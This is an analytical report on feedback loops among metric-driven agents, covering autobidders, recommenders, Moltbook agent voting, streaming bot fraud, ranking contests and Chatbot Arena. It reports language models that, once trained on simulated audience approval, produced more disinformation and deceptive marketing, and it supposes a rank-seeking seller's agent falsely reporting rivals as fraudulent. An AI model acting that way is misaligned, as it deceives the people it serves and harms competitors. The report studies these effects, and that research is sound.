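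Half is a low minimum, and some stable outcomes come close to it. In the two-bidder market, the state in which one advertiser wins everything yields $3 of a possible $4. If the preferred items were worth $10 instead of $2, it would yield $11 of a possible $20. The guarantee also covers only the total, so it doesn't protect the advertiser who wins nothing.

The result from Lucier and colleagues assumes that all advertisers use their algorithm, that its steps are small, and that the values in each round come from one fixed distribution. The chaotic two-bidder example at K = 5 uses much larger steps. Gaitonde and colleagues later extended the budget-only result to markets that mix several related algorithms. They also showed that when advertisers have budgets, every autobidder can have low individual regret while total welfare is an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible.

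In simulations by Lucier and colleagues, bids sometimes did not settle within the time studied, but the autobidders met their constraints and achieved high liquid welfare compared with simpler algorithms. Gaitonde and colleagues used records of about 2.4 million auctions from Microsoft's Bing to simulate autobidders that followed budgets and all learned at once. Each agent's total regret grew at about the 0.57th power of the number of second-price auctions, so a hundred times as many auctions would cut the regret per auction to about a seventh.

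### Evidence from live platforms

The clearest live example of bids failing to settle comes from Snap, the company behind Snapchat. In *Feedback Control for Small Budget Pacing*, Apparaju, Niu and Qi (2025) tested autobidders that lower their bid multiplier when spending runs ahead of a plan and raise it when spending falls behind. Their first new version made larger corrections the further spending was from the plan. Spending surged above the plan and then collapsed, and the multiplier kept oscillating. Compared with Snap's existing system, the average deviation from the spending plan was 88 percent larger and the multiplier's volatility was 133 percent higher. The researchers attribute this to "excessive loop gain".

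Averaging spending over the last 20 updates was meant to calm the system, but corrections came too late and the deviation was 173 percent larger than with the existing system. A version with smaller steps reduced the deviation by 13 percent and the volatility by 54 percent, although campaigns could take almost half a day to reach a steady state.

The average cost of showing the advertisements changed by less than 3 percent in every version, so an advertiser who watched only that number would have missed the oscillation. The test involved small budgets rather than return targets, and the feedback loop was between each autobidder and its own spending. It is therefore good evidence that step size and delay matter on a real platform, but not that rivals cause each other to oscillate.

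Return targets are also difficult to meet because purchases are rare. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) explains that autobidders update every few minutes, and most of those intervals contain no purchase. If an agent reacted only to observed purchases, its measured return would jump between zero and a very high figure, and its bids could become highly unstable. A common solution is to use predicted purchases, which give a smoother signal, but an error in the predictions then affects every bid.

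Large platforms run return targets successfully by their own measures. *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search* (2025) reports a 22-day test with 300,000 advertisers on Taobao, the Chinese shopping site. A new autobidder with a return target raised the value of goods sold by 5.1 percent compared with the previous method. This is evidence about average performance, but the 22-day total could rise even if individual bids did not settle. The paper also lists industry warning signs for budget-based bidding, such as spending more than 10 percent of a day's budget within 15 minutes, so platforms evidently regard sudden bursts of spending as a practical risk.

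*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment by Zhao and colleagues on Alibaba's search advertising, with 1,000 competing advertisements. When each autobidder pursued only its own result, the autobidders bid up costs and reduced the group's gains. Adding a reward for cooperation restored the gains. The harm was higher prices rather than cycles or chaos, and this can happen even when bids are steady.

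Researchers are also starting to test bidding methods on whole markets. *PlatformBid* (2026) extends an earlier single-advertiser benchmark to simulated auctions in which many advertisers use learned bidding policies. It measures results for the platform as well as for each advertiser, and sets a minimum price so that the agents cannot all profit by bidding low. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (2026), LinkedIn, Yahoo and Alibaba have built systems that use feedback to correct spending. Pinterest's system learns suitable settings for each campaign.

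*Convergence of Pacing Dynamics in Second-Price Auction Markets* (Afiouni and Kroer, 2026), which studies autobidders with budgets, offers a possible reason why such systems usually work. If every bid in a market rises by 1 percent, each advertiser's spending rises by 1 percent. Part of that increase comes from the advertiser's own higher bids, which win it more items, and part from its rivals' higher bids, which change its prices and can take items away. The paper proves that bids settle at a single outcome if each advertiser's spending responds more to its own multiplier than to all its rivals' multipliers combined. This condition holds when enough rivals make similar bids for each type of item, because an advertiser facing higher bids then loses some items instead of just paying more for all of them.

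The two-bidder example fails this condition completely. Each bidder wins its preferred item by a wide margin, so the rival's bid sets the whole price and a small change in the winner's own bid has no effect on it. Afiouni and Kroer warn of possible instability in parts of real markets where one advertiser consistently beats much weaker competitors by a large margin. An advertiser in a second-price auction can check for this by comparing its bids with the prices it pays. If the prices are usually far below the bids, its spending depends mainly on its rivals' bids, and small changes to its own multiplier will do little to correct that spending.

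## Recommenders and content agents judged by engagement

Autobidders buy advertising space on pages where another agent, a recommender, often chooses the rest of the content. A recommender picks posts, videos or songs for each user, and platforms judge it by engagement, such as clicks, likes, shares and viewing time. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca write in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) that recommended items now make up the overwhelming majority of the content people consume. Engagement therefore depends on both what people like and what the recommender shows them.

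### How a recommender shapes its own data

A recommender predicts how likely a user is to engage with each item, ranks the items by that prediction, and later retrains on the clicks. People can only click on what they see, and they mostly see the top of the page, so an item that ranks high by luck collects more clicks, which then look like evidence that it deserved its rank.

Suppose two equally good videos compete for the same viewers, and in the first week one gets 52 percent of the clicks by chance. The recommender then favours the leader by showing each video in proportion to the square of its clicks the week before. Viewers like both equally, so each video's clicks are proportional to how often it is shown. Over the next six weeks, the leader's share rises to 54, 58, 65, 78, 93 and 99 percent.

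Near an even split, each round doubles the lead, so the loop gain is 2. Unlike a book's price, a share of clicks can't keep growing, so the growth stops near 100 percent. By then, viewers appear from the data to prefer one video by 99 to 1, but with different luck in the first week they would have appeared to prefer the other.

The loop weakens when viewers also find the videos in other ways. If the ranking controls only 40 percent of exposure and the other 60 percent is split evenly between the two videos, the loop gain falls to 0.8 and the initial lead fades. *EchoTrace* (2026) uses a similar parameter in its simulated loop, α, which is the fraction of new training data that comes from recommendations. The rest comes from users' real activity in the same period. On a platform where people find most items through search or friends, α would be low.

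In a simulation published in 2018, *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Allison Chaney, Brandon Stewart and Barbara Engelhardt compared recommenders that trained once with recommenders that kept retraining on clicks they had influenced. They gave each simulated user known tastes, so they could calculate how much the user gained from each item. Retraining made users' choices more alike without making the users better off. The users who lost the most tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to other people's.

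Most later evidence also comes from simulations. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) describes simulation as the main method when researchers can't experiment on a live platform, and cites work in which repeated retraining increased the advantage of popular items. Simulations can isolate the effect of retraining, but the size of that effect depends on how the simulated users respond to what they see.

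### Creators who adapt

The loop becomes longer when content creators also follow engagement. According to De Pasquale and colleagues, creators shift towards formats and topics that attract it, such as emotional or sensational ones. The recommender then learns from a different set of items, which its own ranking has encouraged.

Nicole Immorlica, Meena Jagadeesan and Brendan Lucier analysed this competition in *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024). In their model, creators can raise engagement by improving quality, which viewers like, or by using tricks such as clickbait, which viewers dislike but respond to. Viewers leave if they expect too much clickbait for the quality on offer.

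In an invented example, a viewer's enjoyment of a video is 2 plus its quality minus its clickbait, and the viewer leaves if enjoyment would fall below zero. Engagement is quality plus clickbait. A unit of quality costs the creator $1, a unit of clickbait costs 10 cents, and the creator has $10 to spend. Clickbait is the cheaper way to raise engagement, but each unit beyond the first 2 must be matched by a unit of quality, or the viewer leaves. The most engaging video the creator can afford has about 8.9 units of quality and 10.9 of clickbait.

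Quality and clickbait therefore rise together, a pattern that Immorlica and colleagues also found in Twitter data. The extra quality is just enough to make the clickbait tolerable, so the viewer's enjoyment is zero. If the platform recommended videos at random, the creator would have no reason to add either, and enjoyment would be 2. Immorlica and colleagues prove that ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than random recommendations.

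They also prove that making clickbait more expensive can lower the average quality of what people watch. In the example, if a unit of clickbait costs 50 cents, the best affordable video has 8 units of clickbait and only 6 of quality, because a creator who uses less clickbait needs less quality to offset it.

The model describes the outcome creators reach but explains little about how they reach it. Like the shuttle companies discussed earlier, the agents can settle on an outcome that is bad for the people they serve.

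### Language models as content makers

Language models make it easier to adapt. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) notes that TikTok's Symphony Assistant already gives creators scripts and recommendations, and raises the question of whether creators who follow the same AI advice will destabilise trends. Creators who use the same assistant could change direction together, like the hotels that shared one pricing model.

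*CHASE* (2026) simulates content makers that repeatedly rewrite their documents to suit a language model that ranks the documents. Over 20 rounds in six subject areas, the features that the ranker rewarded became less aligned with independently judged quality. Control experiments showed that arbitrary rewriting did not explain the changes. The ranker stayed fixed, so the simulation leaves out how a ranking would respond to the makers.

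In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models on an audience's reactions in three settings: sales pitches for Amazon electronics, campaign statements based on candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles. Each setting had 1,024 training items and 1,024 test items. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

For each item, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini then simulated 20 people with different biographies, each of whom commented on the messages and chose one. El and Zou trained the model in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, it learned to reproduce the message that the majority preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. Text feedback also trained it to predict what each simulated person would think.

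Each trained model then competed against its untrained version before the simulated audience, and GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content. Text feedback produced these results with the two models, Qwen and Llama:

| Setting and type of harm | Model | Wins against the untrained version | Harmful messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
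| | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The paper's best-known result is a 7.5 percent gain in engagement on social media alongside 188.6 percent more disinformation. Both figures come from Qwen. The engagement figure is the difference between its 57.5 percent win rate and an even 50 percent, so it does not measure clicks or viewing time. Disinformation rose from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. Some of the errors were small. In one, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80.

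Llama also became more engaging on social media, but its disinformation fell by 29 percent. Before training, it had produced far more disinformation than Qwen, and the two models ended up at similar levels. Training for engagement therefore does not always increase disinformation, and the effect may depend on how much a model produced before training.

In the other two settings, the paper's abstract combines figures from different training runs. It reports 6.3 percent more sales with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, but the run with that sales gain increased deception by only 5.7 percent. The 4.9 percent gain in votes comes from Llama, while the increases of 22.3 percent in disinformation and 12.5 percent in populist rhetoric come from a Qwen run that gained only 2.4 percent in votes. The general pattern still holds, since harmful content rose in nine of the ten comparisons that El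 and Zou highlight.

### What a simulated audience can show

A simulated audience can cheaply compare thousands of messages and identify those likely to appeal to people. El and Zou tested this with real participants, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 56.2 percent of comparisons (520 of 925). The simulated audience had chosen them 55.9 percent of the time.

This test covered only one model in one setting. The participants chose between two product descriptions but did not buy anything, so they had no chance to discover a false claim and stop trusting the seller. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications. They also warn that a simulated audience may favour messages in its own style.

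The amount of harm depends heavily on who the simulated people are. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic details such as age and income, Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 77 percent with text feedback and fell by 12 percent with the other method. The average increase in disinformation across both models and methods was 9 percent, down from 71 percent with the biographies. Misrepresentation in sales and populist rhetoric in elections still rose on average, so those findings are more robust than the one on social media.

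The limits matter less when the real audience also consists of language models. El and Zou point out that a shopping agent reading a sales pitch would closely resemble their simulated customers. In that case, the simulation could predict the outcome better than a test with people.

The experiment did not train models against rivals that were also improving, and the audience stayed the same. The results show which way an audience's approval can push a model, but not whether several models that kept retraining would push each other further every round.

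### Votes by agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, provided a live audience made up largely of agents. The agents write posts, comment and vote, and the site makes posts with more votes more visible. Most of the agents run on a program called OpenClaw. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes a default schedule where an agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook every 30 minutes and carries it out.

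In early February, an account called SelfOrigin announced that its post "will get a lot of upvotes and will become #1", and apologised for tricking agents into voting. Spinner and Illingworth report in *We sent an undercover agent to lurk on Moltbook* that the post reached the top of the leaderboard with 26,729 upvotes and 124 downvotes. The prediction itself may have led agents to upvote the post.

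Spinner and Illingworth think it worked because language models respond to confident claims. They did not test this, and another explanation is possible. Once a few votes had moved the post up the page, agents reading from the top would have seen it and might have voted for it whatever it said. A fair test would be to publish the same post with and without the prediction and give both versions equal exposure.

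Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) found in *Let There Be Claws* that the top 1 percent of accounts received 97.0 percent of all upvotes in the first twelve days. The quarter of accounts that posted earliest received a median of 21 upvotes, compared with 1 for the quarter that posted latest. Earlier accounts had more time to collect votes, which explains part of the difference.

Some of the vote counts are hard to believe. Price and colleagues found a post with 886,840 upvotes, although only 15,083 accounts in their data had posted or commented. Silent accounts may have voted too, but Spinner and Illingworth's bot also found posts describing a flaw that allowed vote manipulation. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, which cover 40 days, the top 1 percent of agents received 43.5 percent of upvotes and no post had more than 7,858. SelfOrigin's post had more than that, so the data sets must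 have missed some posts or recorded votes at different times or in different ways.

Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost no correlation between the length of an agent's post and its upvotes (0.06), but a moderate one between the number of comments and upvotes (0.32). They suggest that early votes made a post more visible, which brought comments and then more votes. They cite a randomised experiment on human users in which a single upvote made further upvotes 32 percent more likely.

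### Agents that post without reacting

Votes can change a site's content only if the agents posting there respond to them. Li, Li and Zhou tested this in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) by dividing each agent's posts into consecutive groups of, for example, ten. They compared the highest-scoring 30 percent of each group with the lowest-scoring 30 percent. If the agent was learning from votes, its next group of posts should have moved closer to the high-scoring posts and further from the low-scoring ones.

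On average, the posts moved towards neither. Li and colleagues repeated the calculation after randomly shuffling the scores within each group and got almost identical results. This held for both meaning and wording. Agents' later posts also did not become more similar to posts they had commented on.

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion from data on 148,000 agents. It compared each agent's behaviour before and after its most upvoted post. The most popular agents published about 60 percent of their posts afterwards, compared with about 35 percent for agents near the middle of the popularity ranking. Among 9,214 agents with enough data, 71 percent wrote posts further from their stated personality after their most upvoted post.

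This is weaker evidence that agents respond to votes. If an agent has three posts and the most popular one is equally likely to be the first, second or third, on average only a third of its posts will come afterwards. Agents with few posts therefore get low figures even if they ignore votes. Feng and colleagues also found that agents drifted away from their stated personalities over time, with or without a popular post. Li and colleagues' comparison with shuffled scores better separates the effect of votes from changes that would have happened anyway.

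On Moltbook, therefore, votes probably affected visibility, which affected later votes, but this feedback loop seems largely not to have extended to content. The agents did not measurably change what they wrote in response to votes, so votes could not steadily pull the content towards whatever scored best.

The open loop could close quickly if someone changed the agents' instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents ignored general advice to upvote good posts until Moltbook made voting an explicit step in the checklist. New limits on how often agents could post changed their behaviour immediately. If a future checklist told every agent to study its most popular posts before posting again, thousands of agents could start responding to votes within an hour. A test run before such a change would then be a poor measure of the new risk.

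*The Moltbook Files* (2026) argues that agreeable posts attract upvotes and push agents further towards seeking approval, which conflicts with Li and colleagues' result. It also reports that models trained on Moltbook posts became less factual. Even if no current agent reacts to votes, they could influence later agents, though more slowly, if companies train new models on the most popular posts. The strength of this effect would depend on how much of the training data comes from such posts.

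### How much people steered the accounts

Moltbook is an imperfect test of what agents do by themselves, because people set up the agents and sometimes directed them. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that operators write files defining an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Some operators bypassed Moltbook's verification to send large amounts of spam. Outside researchers cannot see operators' instructions, as *Behind the Prompt* (2026) points out, so they cannot tell whether an operator asked an agent to pursue votes.

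Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to identify human involvement from the timing of posts. An agent on a fixed schedule should post at regular intervals unless a person prompts it by hand. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent looked autonomous by this measure and 54.8 percent looked human-influenced. None of the six viral trends Li traced clearly began with an autonomous agent. Li also cites the security company Wiz, which found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents.

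Irregular timing does not prove that an account has a human operator. Zerhoudi and colleagues found it in 99 of the 100 most active long-lasting agents, including one whose median gap between actions was 0.012 seconds. A script that works in bursts will also produce irregular gaps. Their measure included comments and Li's covered only posts, but the share of accounts that people steered remains uncertain.

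People could have written SelfOrigin's post or inflated its votes, so the post is weak evidence that agents are easy to persuade. Human involvement is a less likely explanation for the lack of adaptation, because people who wanted attention would have had reason to copy what worked.

### Royalties paid by play count

Unlike Moltbook, where upvotes earned no money, streaming services pay for engagement, which gives people a reason to fake it. Many services put a share of their revenue into a pool and divide it among rights holders by number of plays, so the payment for one play depends on how many plays everyone else has.

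Suppose the pool for one month is $1 million and people play songs 100 million times. Each play earns one cent. Now bot operators upload their own songs and have automated accounts play them 5 million times per operator:

| Bot operators | Total plays | Payment per play | Income per operator | Loss to other artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million | 1.00 cent | – | – |
| 1 | 105 million | 0.95 cents | $47,619 | $47,619 |
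| 10 | 150 million | 0.67 cents | $33,333 | $333,333 |
| 20 | 200 million | 0.50 cents | $25,000 | $500,000 |

Ten operators cut the payment per play by a third, even though real listeners play as much music as before. They also reduce each other's income. The example leaves out any subscription fees the operators pay for their bots, which would add a little to the pool.

A loop begins if the operators respond to the lower payment with more plays. Suppose each of the ten wants $40,000 a month. Each starts with 4 million plays, which would earn that amount at one cent per play, but the added plays lower the payment to 0.71 cents. Each then needs 5.6 million plays to reach its target, and the extra plays lower the payment further. The operators settle at 6.7 million plays each, with a payment of 0.6 cents per play, and other artists lose 40 percent of their income.

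Each of the ten operators wants 4 percent of the pool, so the loop gain is 0.4. The shares add up, as they do for the volume-following trading algorithms. With 25 such operators, the gain would be one, and their plays would keep rising until someone stopped them or the bots became too expensive.

In the best-known criminal case, federal prosecutors in New York charged Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, in September 2024. According to the indictment, Smith obtained hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and used bots to play them billions of times, collecting more than $10 million in royalties over several years. By his own estimate, quoted in the indictment, Smith had 1,040 bot accounts in 2017, each playing about 636 songs a day, for a total of 661,440 daily plays. At half a cent per play, they would earn about $3,300 a day, or $1.2 million a year.

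According to prosecutors, the scheme needed so many songs because 661,440 bot plays a day would have stood out on a single song. Spread over 100,000 songs, that is fewer than seven plays a day each. AI-generated music makes this kind of fraud easier because an operator no longer needs musicians to produce a large catalogue.

The charges concern fake listening that took money from a shared pool, not bots that increased their plays because other bots had lowered the payment per play. The case therefore shows how an automated producer can exploit a play count, but it is not evidence of an escalating feedback loop between operators.

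The streaming service Deezer reported in January 2026 that up to 85 percent of plays of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8 percent of plays across its whole catalogue. Its earlier estimate for AI-generated tracks was up to 70 percent. By January 2026, Deezer was receiving about 60,000 such tracks a day. The figures depend on Deezer's own detection tools, so they miss any fraud those tools cannot recognise.

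AI-generated tracks can have a high fraud rate and still account for only a small share of all fraud. In late 2025, Deezer put their share of all plays at about half a percent. At that level, even if 85 percent of their plays were fraudulent, they would account for only about one in twenty fraudulent plays.

Deezer excludes the fraudulent plays it detects from royalty payments. But fake plays can also attract real listeners if a recommender learns from them. *CoSimRec* (2026) simulates coordinated accounts that promote chosen items and measures how much more often the recommender shows those items to everyone else. Exposure increased in some settings where the recommender responded to feedback, but hardly changed when recommendations were random. A streaming service should therefore remove fake plays from its recommender's training data as well as from its royalty calculation, or the recommender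 may keep promoting the songs those plays boosted after the payments have stopped.

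## Agents judged by rank

The ten songs on a chart can't all move up in the same week, even if they all gain listeners. If one rises from fifth place to second, three others drop a place each. The average rank of the ten is always 5.5, however good the songs become.

If ten sellers each tell an agent to reach the top three in a shop's search results, seven of the agents will be missing their target at any moment. If those seven work harder, some of them push others out of the top three, and the displaced agents then work harder too. The booksellers' loop was visible in their prices, but here the agents only trade places in the ranking as their effort grows, so an owner who watches only the rank can miss the escalation.

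### What a contest costs

In the standard economic model of a contest, often named after the economist Gordon Tullock, an agent's chance of winning a prize equals its share of everyone's effort. Let V be the prize, x_i the amount agent i spends and X the total spending. Agent i's expected profit is

V × x_i / X − x_i.

One more dollar raises its chance of winning by (X − x_i)/X², so it keeps spending until

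V × (X − x_i) / X² = 1.

With n equal agents, each spends X/n, which gives

X = V × (n − 1) / n.

For a prize of $100, the results are:

| Agents | Spending per agent | Total spending | Expected profit per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25.00 | $50.00 | $25.00 |
| 3 | $22.22 | $66.67 | $11.11 |
| 5 | $16.00 | $80.00 | $4.00 |
| 10 | $9.00 | $90.00 | $1.00 |

Two agents together spend half the value of the prize, and ten spend 90 percent of it. If two agents spent only $1 each, each would still have an even chance of winning, with an expected profit of $49. But either could then gain by spending more.

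Whether this spending is waste depends on what it buys. Suppose ten sellers compete for $100 of profit on sales that one of them would have made anyway. If they spend their $90 on faster delivery, and customers value each dollar of it at $1.50, the contest creates $45 more value than it costs. If they spend it on fake reviews, the $90 is lost, and customers may also end up with a worse product. A useful check is whether anyone would want what the money buys if there were no ranking.

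Lowering the cost of effort does not reduce spending on the contest. If a language model halves the cost of rewriting a product page, the formula gives twice as much rewriting for the same $90.

The spending may also fail to settle. If every agent chooses the best response to what the others spent in the last round, the loop gain near the balanced point is −(n − 2)/2, which is −0.5 with three agents and −1.5 with five. Five agents that start at $15 each instead of $16 move to $17.46, then $13.73, then $19.19. Smaller steps reduce these swings, as they did for the autobidders. But an agent told only to raise its rank, regardless of cost, has no reason to stop at $16.

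### Tournaments and sabotage

Employers sometimes set up contests on purpose, for example by promoting one of several vice-presidents. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, modelled two workers who compete for a higher and a lower payment. Each worker's output is the sum of a skill level, which is costly to acquire, and luck. Only the order matters, not the winning margin. Each worker invests in skill until

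C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0).

Here μ is the worker's average output, C′(μ) is the cost of raising it by one unit, and W₁ − W₂ is the gap between the two payments. The term g(0) measures how likely luck is to leave two workers with the same average output almost tied. When luck matters more, near ties are rarer and an extra unit of average output is less likely to decide the contest, so the employer needs a larger gap.

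Suppose each unit of output is worth $10, an average output of μ costs a worker μ²/2 dollars, and luck has a standard deviation of 10 units. The best output is 10 units per worker, worth $100 at a cost of $50. A gap of about $354 between the payments leads both workers to produce that amount. If the employer doubles the gap, each worker produces 20 units, which are worth $200 but cost $200, so the gain disappears.

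Lazear and Rosen prove that the right gap between prizes makes a tournament as efficient as paying workers for each unit they produce, if the workers are indifferent to risk. A tournament can be cheaper to run when rank is easier to observe than output. However, someone has to set the gap according to what the output is worth. Nobody does this for the top place in a web search, where the prize is whatever traffic that place attracts.

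In this model, workers can change only their own output. But a worker's chance of winning depends on the difference between the two outputs, so lowering the rival's output by one unit would help as much as raising their own by one. In the example, either change is worth about $10 to the worker. If hiding customer details from a colleague costs the worker $2 per unit of output the colleague loses, the worker gains about $8 per unit and the employer loses $10.

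In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, Lazear (1989) concluded that when workers are rewarded by comparison with each other, narrowing pay differences reduces this kind of uncooperative behaviour. Some narrowing is therefore efficient, although pay differences also motivate useful effort.

Having more rivals makes sabotaging one of them less attractive. In the contest with ten equal agents, an extra dollar of an agent's own effort raises its chance of winning nine times as much as removing a dollar of one rival's effort. But removing a dollar of effort from each of the nine rivals helps as much as adding a dollar of its own. A seller's agent might harm all its rivals at once by reporting every competing listing as fraudulent. If its only target is first place, winning by either method counts as success.

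### Students competing for the top search result

Search engines rank pages, and writers revise their pages to rank higher. Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017) studied this in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* with 52 students and 31 search queries. For each query, five students (six in one case) wrote texts of up to 150 words, and a program with undisclosed rules ranked them. Over eight rounds, the students saw the ranking and revised their texts. Higher ranks improved their course grades.

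Students who lost imitated earlier winners, without knowing which features the program measured. Texts that lost at least four times in a row before winning had gradually become more like earlier winners, for example in how many of the query's words they used. Raifer and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model, that making a text more like the last winner is a sensible strategy for an author who knows only past rankings, because it minimises the most the author could regret after learning the true ranking rule.

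Most students held first place for no more than three rounds in a row. Winning texts often became more repetitive and used more of the query's words, even though the organisers penalised obvious keyword stuffing. *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification* (2020) cites this study as evidence that ranking competition narrows the range of topics, even when authors use only legitimate methods.

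Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) ran later competitions in which each text had to rank well for several queries, and sometimes let authors use generative AI. Authors still copied past winners, though somewhat less when they could use AI.

### Language models as competitors

Researchers then entered language models as authors. In *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models* (2025), programs that prompted a model to revise texts competed against students, and the best programs did well. In *RLRF* (2025), Mordo, Dekel and colleagues trained models specifically to win. Five agents started each game with the same text and revised it over 30 rounds, seeing only the texts and their ranking. Each competition had 50 games, one per query.

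The training data were pairs of texts, one that a ranking program had put first and one that it had put last. In one version, the pairs came from separate revisions of a single text, so the model could learn only what the ranking program preferred. In the other, they came from simulated competitions between copies of the model, so it could also learn how rivals behave. With the Mistral model, the results against four untrained agents built on various models were:

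| Training data | Rounds won by the trained agent | Rounds won by the best untrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Separate revisions | 29% | 20% |
| Simulated competitions | 60% | 11% |

Five equally good agents would each win 20 percent. Mistral had been the weakest of the four models before training, so the improvement is large. Mordo and colleagues conclude that an agent has to learn about both its opponents and the ranking program. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of learning about opponents, because the competitions seem to have supplied about 30 times as many training pairs. The result also varied by model, and a Llama agent trained on simulated competitions only tied with its best rival at 24 percent.

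This kind of advantage lasts only while rivals lack it. If all five agents had the same training, each would again win 20 percent on average. When several trained agents competed, their texts became more alike.

The competition made the texts more useful. In the first round, the trained agent's texts were more relevant to the query than those of its untrained rivals. By the thirtieth, the untrained agents had narrowed the gap, as all the agents moved towards similar, highly relevant texts. These texts then hardly changed. This benefits someone who reads only the top result, but someone who reads all five learns little more than from reading one.

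*A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reports that the losers copy the winner, whether the competitors are people, language-model agents or a mixture, and that this copying makes the texts less varied. It also cites evidence that language-model rankers favour text written by language models. A human author's text could therefore rank below one that is no better.

The evidence on quality is mixed. In the *CHASE* simulation discussed earlier, rewriting for rank weakened the link between rank and quality, though the changes varied greatly by subject area. This need not contradict the result on relevance, since a text can match a query closely and still be thin or poorly supported.

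A ranking program could counteract the copying by rewarding variety. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) uses game theory to assess whether authors' texts stop changing under such ranking rules and how varied the texts remain. It assumes that authors know the rule, which authors on the web usually don't.

### Competing for citations in AI answers

Answer engines, such as ChatGPT when it searches the web, write a reply and cite a few pages. Publishers now compete for those citations, and many rewrite their pages in the hope that language models will cite them more often. *C-SEO Bench* (2025) tested such rewriting methods while varying how many competing pages used them. Most had little effect, and the overall gains shrank as more pages used them. Older methods that moved a page higher in the list of sources given to the model worked much better.

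*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark of about 1,900 queries and 16,360 documents. Only three of 54 combinations of method and subject area showed a significant improvement, none of them in question answering, and several methods lowered a page's rank. In a separate study of online shopping, ten of fifteen common rewriting methods had no effect or a negative one.

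More sophisticated agents can do better. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) trained a model to combine rewriting strategies while accounting for competitors, and the model outperformed 15 single strategies and two agent-based methods. The contest formula suggests that much of this gain would disappear once competitors had equally good tools.

Evidence from live engines is consistent with the benchmark results. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) analysed 90 days of answers in two markets. Among pages on the same website, those that followed commonly recommended practices received no more citations than others. Pages whose titles and paragraphs matched people's questions did receive more, but the engine's search explained much more of the difference in citations. Money spent on the recommended practices was therefore probably wasted, even from the publisher's point of view.

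An answer engine can also change what the contest rewards. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) proposes a rule that favours facts supported by sources and penalises suspected manipulation. Publishers would then compete partly by adding information readers can use. The model covers one platform with one group of publishers, so it leaves out publishers that write for several engines.

### The ranking of chat models

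Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023, ranks chat models by public vote. A visitor enters a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into scores that account for each opponent's strength.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. They found that some companies tested many private versions of a model and published only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025.

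Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are identical, because each score is partly luck. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the margins of error overlap, since each score was uncertain by about 20 points either way. This does not answer the objection, because a company that can publish the luckier score benefits from that uncertainty. With margins of that size, the best of 27 identical versions would on average score a little over 20 points too high.

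The two sides disagree about how large the effect is in practice. In the paper's simulations, it is about 50 points from testing 20 versions according to the text, but about 100 points from testing 10 according to a summary. LMArena replied that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It estimates an effect of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in.

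New votes remove the part of a score that was luck, but not real differences between versions. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models ranked between them. LMArena considers it a benefit that companies can find their best version this way. It is a benefit if voters prefer better answers, but the same process also selects for a confident tone or a pleasing layout if voters sometimes prefer those.

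Private testing also gives companies data. Google received an estimated 19.2 percent of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4 percent, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) received 29.7 percent between them. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the Arena itself.

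The paper also reports that the site stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without notice, although it listed only 47 as retired. This can make scores less reliable, because the statistical method needs enough comparisons linking all the models.

LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any company could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. The paper discloses that several of its authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes.

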